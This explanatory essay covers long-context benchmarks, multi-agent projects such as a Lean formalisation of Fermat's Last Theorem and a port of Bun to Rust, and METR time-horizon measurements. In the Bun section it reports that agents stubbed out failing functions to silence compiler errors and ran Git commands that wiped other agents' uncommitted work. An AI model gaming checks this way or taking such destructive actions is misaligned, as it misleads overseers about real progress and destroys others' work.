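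The pass mark mixes a model's general ability with its sensitivity to length. LWM fails at every length tested, yet its score fell only 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1's fell 30. The errors are more informative. Hsieh and colleagues examined Yi-34B, a Chinese model with a 200,000-token window. When decoy needles filled the haystack, its score fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens. On a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its output was copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt. On questions about very long texts, it did little better than it had without them.

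### Context rot

Many long-context tests get harder as they get longer, because there are more words to count or more facts to combine. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) avoided this by keeping the question and answer fixed and changing only the amount of text around them. Chroma makes a search database for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers shouldn't put everything in the context window. But the study's design is careful, and Chroma published the code. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight lengths and with the answer in 11 different positions.

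In one test, models had to search a text for the best writing advice its author had received from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week. One decoy gave advice from a college professor, and another gave advice from a high school classmate. A single decoy lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, especially in long inputs. Claude models often responded that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

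Performance also fell faster as inputs got longer when the wording of the answer was less similar to the question. The models could match the same pairs in short inputs, so the matching alone wasn't too hard. In another comparison, Chroma gave models either a chat history of more than 100,000 tokens or only the roughly 300 relevant tokens, and they answered better from the short version.

People still often cite RULER and the Chroma report as reasons to distrust long context windows. *Don't trust large context windows* (Garrit, 2026) cites both and argues that models' recall degrades after about 100,000 tokens, whatever the advertised length. That was a reasonable summary of the models in those tests, but most of them were one or two generations old when Garrit wrote.

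### Scores in 2026

Developers now report results on harder tests. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a user in a very long conversation repeatedly makes nearly identical requests, such as asking for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the sixth. The table shows scores on the eight-needle version at or near a million tokens. The earliest scores come from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, the next ones from CodingFleet, and the last two from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra.

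| Model | MRCR v2 score | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | AI Insight Log |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

OpenAI's own figures average over inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, and the other figures may not, so small differences between the two mean little. But the score rose from 36.6% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September with the same window of 1.05 million tokens. On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Willison thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

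MRCR mostly tests retrieval, however. The model has to tell similar passages apart and count them, but it doesn't have to reason about what they say. Graphwalks requires more reasoning. It fills the context window with a list of links between nodes, each named by a random-looking code. In the easier version, the model lists a node's parents, which are all the nodes that link to it. In the harder version, breadth-first search, the model starts at one node and follows links outward for several steps. Missed links compound, so a model that finds 95% of the links at each step reaches only about 86% of the nodes three steps away.

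CodingFleet reports that at a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% on MRCR but 58.5% on the parents task and 45.4% on breadth-first search. Anthropic's models improved quickly on breadth-first search, the harder task. CodingFleet gives about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, and Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's results from June, gives 68.1% for Opus 4.8 and 79.4% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 97.5% on the parents task.

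Mythos 5 scored 91.1% on the search at 256,000 tokens and lost about 12 points when the input was four times as long. Chroma's criticism of Graphwalks applies here, because a longer input also means a larger graph. Some of that loss comes from the harder problem and would occur even if the model read the millionth token as accurately as the first.

A third kind of test uses real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses ProgramBench as its long-context test. An agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way, without internet access or tools that recover the original source. The programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Some runs filled the whole million-token window. These results are good evidence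 that models can do useful work with very long contexts, but poor evidence about whether performance declines as the context grows, because the average includes short runs and large programs would be harder to rebuild with any window.

By September 2026, effective context for finding a passage was nearly as long as the full context window. Effective context for multi-step reasoning over the whole input lagged further behind, at least in the models with published Graphwalks scores, but the gap was closing fast.

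### Why performance declines with length

One cause is distracting text, and the attention formula suggests how it interferes. The weights must add up to 1, so each added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose the relevant token's score, before the exponential, is 10 higher than every other token's. Because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, it counts as much as 22,000 ordinary tokens. It gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. A distracting token with a similar score takes a large share even in a short text. An answer worded differently from the question would have a smaller score advantage, which fits Chroma's finding that length hurts performance more for such answers.

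This is a simplification, because a model has thousands of attention heads, and training can teach some of them to produce larger differences in attention scores. An advantage of 17 instead of 10 would restore the 96% at a million tokens. Models can therefore learn to overcome dilution, and the 2026 scores suggest that some have.

Errors that enter the context can do more harm than irrelevant text. Breunig calls this context poisoning and gives an example from Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a Pokémon game. The player has to give a guard lemonade in the 1996 original, but tea in a 2004 remake. The model mistakenly acted as if it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. A longer window doesn't help with this, and may make it worse by keeping the mistake in the context for longer.

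The position of the relevant text is a second proposed cause. Researchers found that older models used facts at the start or end of a long input better than facts in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". Chroma found no notable difference among the 11 needle positions it tested, so position can't explain the decline it measured, though it may still matter in more complex tasks.

The third problem is a shortage of long training examples. Few documents run to a million tokens, and in those that do, a model can predict most words from the preceding page or two. Pretraining therefore gives a model little practice at using information from half a million tokens earlier. Most models also represent a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors by angles that depend on that position, and a text longer than any in training produces combinations of angles that did not occur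 in training. Hsieh and colleagues found that the scores of LWM models dropped abruptly on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

Training on longer texts doesn't automatically fix this. The LWM version trained on texts of up to a million tokens did worse at 256,000 tokens than the version trained on up to 512,000. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to too little training after a change in how the model encoded position. Qwen2, whose training texts went up to only 32,000 tokens, was among the best open models they tested. The quality and amount of training on long texts seem to matter more than their maximum length. Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks may also help, because it rewards a model for using the right detail however far back it is. That would fit the timing of the 2026 gains, but OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning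 and alignment, so the cause can't be determined from its announcement.

### Longer windows or better use of them

From 2020 to early 2024, longer windows were essential. GPT-3's window held only 2,048 tokens, so no improvement in training would have let it read a novel in one go, let alone a codebase. Today's agents couldn't have fit even their instructions and a few tool results in that space.

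Since then, progress has come more from better use of the context window than from enlarging it. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a million-token window in February 2024, and nearly three years later the leading models have about the same. Over that period, models went from answering questions about long documents to rebuilding whole programs. The two exceptions to the flat trend in window size also support this conclusion. Llama 4 Scout had a window ten times as large but had little impact, and GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4.1 with less than half its window.

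Better use of context is hard to separate from better models in general, though. RULER includes a fairly clean comparison of three Yi models with the same data and training length. The 34-billion-parameter model scored much higher than the 6-billion one and declined less as inputs grew. More recently, OraCore's *Gemma 4 brings 256K context to open models* gives MRCR scores at 128,000 tokens of 66.4% for the 31-billion-parameter version and 43.4% for the 12-billion one. Both comparisons support Pachocki's view that trouble with long contexts is largely a result of the model being weak.

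Claude Opus 4.7 is hard to reconcile with the view that long-range retrieval is what holds models back. It succeeded Opus 4.6, yet its MRCR score at a million tokens was less than half as high. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a trade-off in calibration, not a loss of capability. If so, the benchmark partly measures how a model behaves when it is unsure. Either way, a developer can improve a model for most purposes while its long-range retrieval gets worse.

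Most benchmarks behind indices such as the ECI need far fewer than a million tokens, so those indices would barely reflect an improvement at that length. A longer window could still help someone a lot if their work involves a codebase of several million lines. Longer windows may also matter more from now on. Until 2026, models would mostly have lost track of the extra text, but GPT-6 Astra can find almost anything in the window it has. Whether it would benefit from ten million tokens depends on how well agents can manage without them by summarising their history and keeping notes.

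## Agents that work for days beyond their context window

In August 2026, a team of Anthropic's agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote about six billion tokens in 11 days, roughly 6,000 times what a million-token window holds. In May, other agents had translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, enough to fill the same window more than five times at roughly ten tokens a line. A finite window doesn't rule out long work, but a person or an agent has to decide what information to provide for each stretch of it.

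### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising it means writing out every step, including those a human author would skip, in a language such as Lean that a computer can check. Mathematicians expected this to take years.

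The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The work succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements. If a statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent can split it into smaller ones and prove the original assuming those hold. Other agents look up which unproved pieces are ready, take one, and submit a proof. The platform checks each proof using only the statements directly below the one being proved, and marks a statement proved once everything below it is proved. An agent therefore needs one statement, its immediate pieces and any useful earlier results in its context window, and can ignore the other 13 million lines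 of the project.

Lean can check a proof, but it can't identify a false statement before agents waste days trying to prove it. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents caught a false statement this way on the ninth day, corrected it and finished that whole branch in under three hours. On the last day, a false lemma got past one reviewer, who had argued a case instead of computing it. A second agent did the computation and found a counterexample.

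The finished proof has 29,511 theorems. Because the platform had checked them one at a time, the team recompiled them all and then built them as a single project. Two outside checking tools also accepted the result. But the work was divided into small pieces, and agents that saw only their own piece kept proving things that others had already proved. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

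DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, concludes that the environments agents work in matter as much as the models. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the failed attempts support it. However, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or steering from a researcher. They used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Their shared memory was a Git repository, which records every version of every file, and an ordinary database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

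So a better model may have made the specialised platform unnecessary. But the second team also started with the definitions, a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. Its instructions therefore already contained much of what the first team had to work out and remember.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate his program Bun from Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that result. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but he is frank about what went wrong.

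Before translating anything, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Agents then went through every data structure and recorded in a second file how long each field's memory had to remain valid. Later agents followed both files, so they didn't have to make the same decisions again and risk making them differently.

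The work divided easily because the Zig code was in 1,448 files averaging about 370 lines each, a tiny fraction of a context window. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows, saw only the changed code and not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

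Automatic checks then identified the remaining work. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness saved to files and divided among 64 agents. Bun's test suite came next, with over a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

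| | Fermat, August | Fermat, November | Bun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | About 64 at a time |
| Duration | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 11 days |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | About 2 billion | 690 million |
| Shared record | Graph of statements | Git and a database | Guide files, Git, error lists |
| Unit of work | One theorem | Parts assigned by a lead agent | One file, error group or test |
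| Automatic check | Lean | Lean | Compiler and tests |

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a third project with an even simpler setup, in which Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler from scratch. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, in nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of $20,000.

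### Compaction

All three projects split the work into pieces. An agent with one long, continuous job usually relies on compaction instead. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) defines it as a rule that applies after every step:

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar{z}_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| \le B \\ \mathcal{C}(\bar{z}_{t+1}; B) & \text{if } |\bar{z}_{t+1}| > B \end{cases}$$

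Here $\bar{z}_{t+1}$ is the context so far plus the agent's latest action and its result, $B$ is the token budget, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the compressor, often the same model instructed to summarise. Once the context exceeds the budget, the summary becomes the only history the agent has.

The next compaction summarises the summary. If each pass keeps a detail 90% of the time, the detail has only a 35% chance of surviving ten passes. Instructions are especially vulnerable. An order from the first hour never to touch a certain folder may not matter again for two days, so a summary of recent work can easily omit it. A harness can prevent this by copying the original instructions back into the context unchanged, but that doesn't preserve what the agent learned along the way.

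Compaction can also fail without anyone noticing. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), the requested summary length didn't match the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had finished, and the average job went from 22 turns to 30. The run kept producing results, and someone looking only at the number of turns might have thought the agents were being more thorough.

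Some newer designs try to avoid the loss. In *Context as an Environment* (2026), the full history stays outside the window, and the model writes small programs that search it and return a short extract. This loses nothing, but the model still has to realise there is something to look for. In *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026), Li, Lyu and colleagues trained a small model to prune the context of a larger one, which cut token use eightfold in one test. Their 7-billion-parameter pruner performed as well as GPT-4o at this task.

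### Notes and stale facts

Notes let information outlast a session. At the start of a later task, the harness searches for the notes that best match the task and puts them in the context window. The search usually looks for similar text, which works until a fact changes, because the outdated note resembles the task just as closely as the current one.

Memory systems handle such changes badly. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a benchmark of changed facts on which two widely used systems, Mem0 and Zep, scored 18 and 7 out of 100. One remedy is to delete the old fact when a new one arrives. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system that does this, with two models deciding what to delete. With the stronger model, GLM-4.6, the system completely lost only 1.3% of facts and answered 98% of questions correctly. With a smaller model, it also deleted unrelated facts and answered about 81% of questions correctly.

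Better models alone may not fix memory, although that result suggests they will. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) comes close to changing one factor at a time. Agents using a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, accepted an outdated or otherwise misleading value 61% to 66% of the time, whether they had the whole history in the window or used one of three memory systems. A stronger model changed that rate by only 1 to 3 points with the full history and with two of the memory systems. With the third, StateMem, which records the current value explicitly, the rate fell from 64.3% to 49.1%, and correct answers rose from 75 to 117. So the stronger model helped only when the memory was well organised, and that organisation barely helped the small model. The full history already fit in the window, so a longer one would not have helped.

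Rewriting notes to keep them tidy can also introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested a memory of at most 50 items over 200 rounds of revision on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. By the end, agents running on models with 4 and 9 billion parameters won at most one more game than they did without memory. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), repeated rewriting increasingly changed the recorded timing and certainty of events, and in one case a model turned plans for the future into something already under way. When the researchers gave three open models a distorted memory instead of a correct one, failure rates rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. A missing memory was about as harmful, but an agent is more likely to notice that it doesn't know something than that its notes are wrong.

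Much of this evidence comes from small models, and frontier models do better. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI reports 75.1% success at updating outdated context on its own test, compared with 9.4% in 2024. But on Memora, a benchmark that Genies built to imitate months of conversations, even the strongest systems scored in the low 20s out of 100 when the conversations covered three months. Spot checks on newer models, including Claude Fable 5, did not change that conclusion.

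When an agent can act, a bad memory can lead to wrong actions as well as wrong answers. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They note that a stored password may let an agent into a system long after the user meant to withdraw access, and that an old summary may override fresh evidence because it matches the search better. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) adds the risk of goal drift, in which biased memories gradually pull an agent away from its instructions. Ding and colleagues found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving information, with less on governing it, removing it or recovering from errors. They call rollback, or undoing a bad memory and whatever followed from it, the rarest capability. Sumner could undo a bad change to Bun because Git had kept the previous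 version, but many memory systems have no equivalent.

### Sub-agents with fresh windows

The third method is to give parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic (2026) describes a lead agent that starts sub-agents, each with its own context, and assigns each a specific task. If 50 sub-agents each read 400,000 tokens and send back a 2,000-token report, together they read 20 million tokens but add only 100,000 to the lead agent's context.

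A sub-agent works only from its brief and the shared files. When Sumner's workflow called for agents to get every part of Bun to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones, which made the errors go away. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

Agents working at the same time can also destroy each other's work. Two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a Git command that set aside uncommitted changes in the copy of the code they all shared. Another brought changes back, and then an agent ran a command that wipes uncommitted changes. Sumner banned such commands and split the agents among four copies, 16 to a copy. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one machine, more than half the runs had to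 be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The team gave each of its 1,000 agents a separate virtual machine.

These teams all gave their agents narrow tasks or fixed roles, which avoids the harder problem of getting agents to work together as long-lived equals with their own goals. Much of the work in a human organisation gets done this way, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents struggle with it. It found that they cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result.

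### Managing context or enlarging it

Gu (2026) generalises from cases like these in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*. He argues that the key issue is "not only context size" but also context governance, his term for deciding what to retrieve, compress, refresh, trust and keep active at each step. He expects progress in agents to depend as much on the system around the model as on stronger models. His best evidence is that redesigning the interface between an agent and its computer substantially raised scores on a bug-fixing benchmark with the same model.

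Gu writes an agent's performance over a long job as

$$P_H = \Phi(R, M, C, S, O, G)$$

where $R$ is the model's reasoning, $M$ its memory, $C$ the way the harness builds each context, $S$ the choice of skills and tools, $O$ the control loop and $G$ verification and governance. He is clear that this is a way of organising the subject and that $\Phi$ has no actual formula. It therefore can't show which factor matters most. He also concedes that $R$ and $C$ are the hardest to separate, since a stronger model can cope with a messier context.

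The Fermat project supports the weaker claim, that managing context matters as well as the size of the window, because its agents failed with poor records and succeeded with good ones. A larger window still helps when the whole history can fit in it. *Ground Truth First* cites a test in which an agent that kept its own limited notes did 15 points worse on changed facts than one with the full conversation. Its score fell from 68% to 28% as the conversations grew 24 times longer. An agent can make a mistake whenever it decides what to leave out, and a larger window postpones that decision, though not for long enough in a project of six billion tokens.

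### Is continual learning the missing piece?

Even good notes might be the wrong kind of memory. According to AI Engineer, external memory changes what information a model receives, while continual learning changes its parameters. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* argues that the lack of continual learning is a huge bottleneck. People are useful at work, he says, largely because they build up context, learn from their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He compares current models to saxophone students who each get one attempt before the teacher sends them away and gives the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody could learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were.

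*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but, like GPT-4, 0% for storing long-term memories. The zero reflects the paper's choice to treat a very long context window as a workaround for missing memory and give it no credit in that category. Someone who only cares whether the work gets done could reasonably give credit for it.

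The two 11-day projects are the best reply to Patel. After a mistake on Bun, Sumner added a rule, and all the agents that needed it got it at once, which never happens with human colleagues. A person could also read, correct or delete the rule, which is much harder to do with a change spread across billions of parameters. The memory features that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026 follow this approach. *Supersede* describes background processes that rewrite a user's stored memory to keep it current.

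But on Bun, Sumner did much of the learning. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents' output, noticed what kept going wrong and had Claude change the process. The notes preserved his lessons well, but they aren't evidence that the agents would have found them without him. The November Fermat run is stronger evidence for the reply, because 1,000 agents organised themselves in a database with no researcher directing them. But it lasted little more than a day, and Patel is talking about an employee who gets better over months.

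Updating a model's parameters to teach it something new can damage what it already knows, a tension that Ding and colleagues discuss as the plasticity-stability problem. Agents would also still need good records. *T1* warns that a model trained on attempts in which an agent had lost its history can use capacity learning to cope with the memory loss, without recovering the missing information. A convincing test would put agents in the same job for several months, some with notes and some with parameter updates, and compare how much each group improved. Memora's low scores suggest that notes would work poorly over such a period, but Memora measures whether a system remembers facts about a user, which gives little evidence of whether it becomes more skilled.

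### How far the two projects generalise

Both projects were unusually well suited to agents with limited memory. Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and the agents followed a published exposition of his argument. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the human effort to formalise it, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The Zig version of Bun specified almost exactly what the Rust version should do. In both cases, people or agents could write down the state of the work as a list of theorems, errors or failing tests, and a new agent with an empty context window could start useful work on the next item within minutes.

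Both also had checks that took few resources to run and were rarely wrong. Such checks help catch errors in an agent's notes as well as in its work. An agent with a mistaken note about Bun would write code that failed a test, and the failure would expose the mistake. Without the test, the error would stay in the notes, and later agents would build on it.

The finished work had defects that the checks didn't cover. Lean accepts duplicate lemmas, and the Fermat proof is full of them. Bun's tests missed 19 regressions, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. One began when the port set a storage size to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but no later phase did. The limit on the number of file names Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran into it. The comment was accurate and in the right place, but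 no test failed, so nothing prompted an agent to go back and read it.

Agents can therefore work far beyond their context windows when the job splits into small pieces and a machine can check each one. Bringing a new product to market or running a research group has few such checks, and much of what people know about the work is never written down. Memory could still be the bottleneck there, and so could the difficulty of judging the quality of an agent's work.

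## METR's time horizons and the tasks that are hard to score

If evaluators can't score some kind of work, models may keep getting better at it without anyone knowing by how much. The improvement itself may slow down if developers have no score to use as a reward in reinforcement learning (RL). People who call evaluation the bottleneck often mix up these two claims, but the evidence for them is quite different.

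### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure agents is METR's time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) introduced in March 2025. They thought benchmark percentages had little real-world meaning, so they expressed a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

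METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

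$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the agent's successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 50%.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon because models succeed more often on shorter tasks. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 would succeed on 35% of 20-hour tasks, 65% of 5-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. A 50% success rate can be workable if tests catch every failure, but a user who can't tell a good legal memo from a bad one needs a much higher rate.

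METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Broken tasks would also distort the result. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%.

A 10-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR excludes long jobs that split easily into independent parts, so it counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that standard, the Fermat project was at least partly a very large number of shorter tasks, so it doesn't show that models have a horizon of years.

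### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks may be harder because errors compound, as they do over the steps of a maths solution. If a single mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). At 99.9%, it completes the job about 90% of the time. Making a tenth as many errors increases the job length at which it succeeds half the time about tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. This fits an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

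Agents can recover from mistakes, as reasoning models do when they work through a problem in writing. Success then depends mostly on how many errors go unnoticed, which varies a lot between tasks of the same length. A compiler catches many programming mistakes in seconds, while a wrong guess about what a customer wants may go undetected for a month.

METR's data also suggest that models fail mostly because some tasks are beyond them, rather than through random slips. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt for about a third and failed on every attempt for another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Running GPT-5 again would therefore not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

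Human time is therefore a useful but rough guide to difficulty, and it may not work at all for some kinds of task. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, and Kwa doesn't know why models didn't do worse on the more expensive jobs.

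### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

In the March 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time barely changed, at 196 days, but recent models were improving considerably faster.

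METR's next major update came on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
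| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein. METR changed its tasks over this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but they allow a rough check of the reported pace. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 19 months takes 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.4 months, which is close to that pace. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached about five and a half hours by September 2026.

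### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the forecast already felt much too conservative, but also warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

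The interval is so wide because the model had solved most of the tasks METR had. With so few failures, the 50% point depends heavily on a small number of very long tasks, and METR had often guessed the human times for those instead of measuring them. Passing or failing one or two more could move the estimate by hours.

The estimates also depended more on the statistical method as the tasks ran out. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, which keeps fitted values from becoming too extreme, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

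Adding longer tasks is expensive if people have to do them first. If an evaluator pays three experts $100 an hour each, timing a two-hour task costs $600 and timing a 40-hour task costs $12,000. Some of the experts will also fail, which leaves no completion time to record. METR's November update did add much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in it are estimates. The extended chart is therefore less persuasive, because part of its appeal was that people had actually been timed doing the work.

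### How robust is the trend?

The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If every human completion time were wrong by the same factor, all the horizons would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

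ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the longest tasks would have taken a typical expert longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

Another criticism is that a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the older part of the trend look less impressive, but it can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch.

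*How to game the METR plot* objects that important conclusions rested on only 14 samples, which METR's larger set of tasks partly fixes. It also argues that the trend is close to a tautology. Once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend, especially as METR mostly tests models it expects to advance the frontier. This goes too far, because the curve doesn't determine when that model comes out. If developers had needed two years to solve the next task, the doubling time would have been much longer. The critic's point that developers train for this kind of task is harder to answer. It means the trend may describe the work they focus on better than other work.

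### Benchmark hours and working hours

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* focuses more on what people infer from the chart, for example that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other areas can be very different. Kwa says horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight, partly because models perceive poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

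METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. In March 2026, METR reported that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Automatic scoring can therefore exaggerate how useful an agent's work is, even in programming.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that staff gave to models, the time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam argues that real work is far messier than the benchmark and that the gap is growing.

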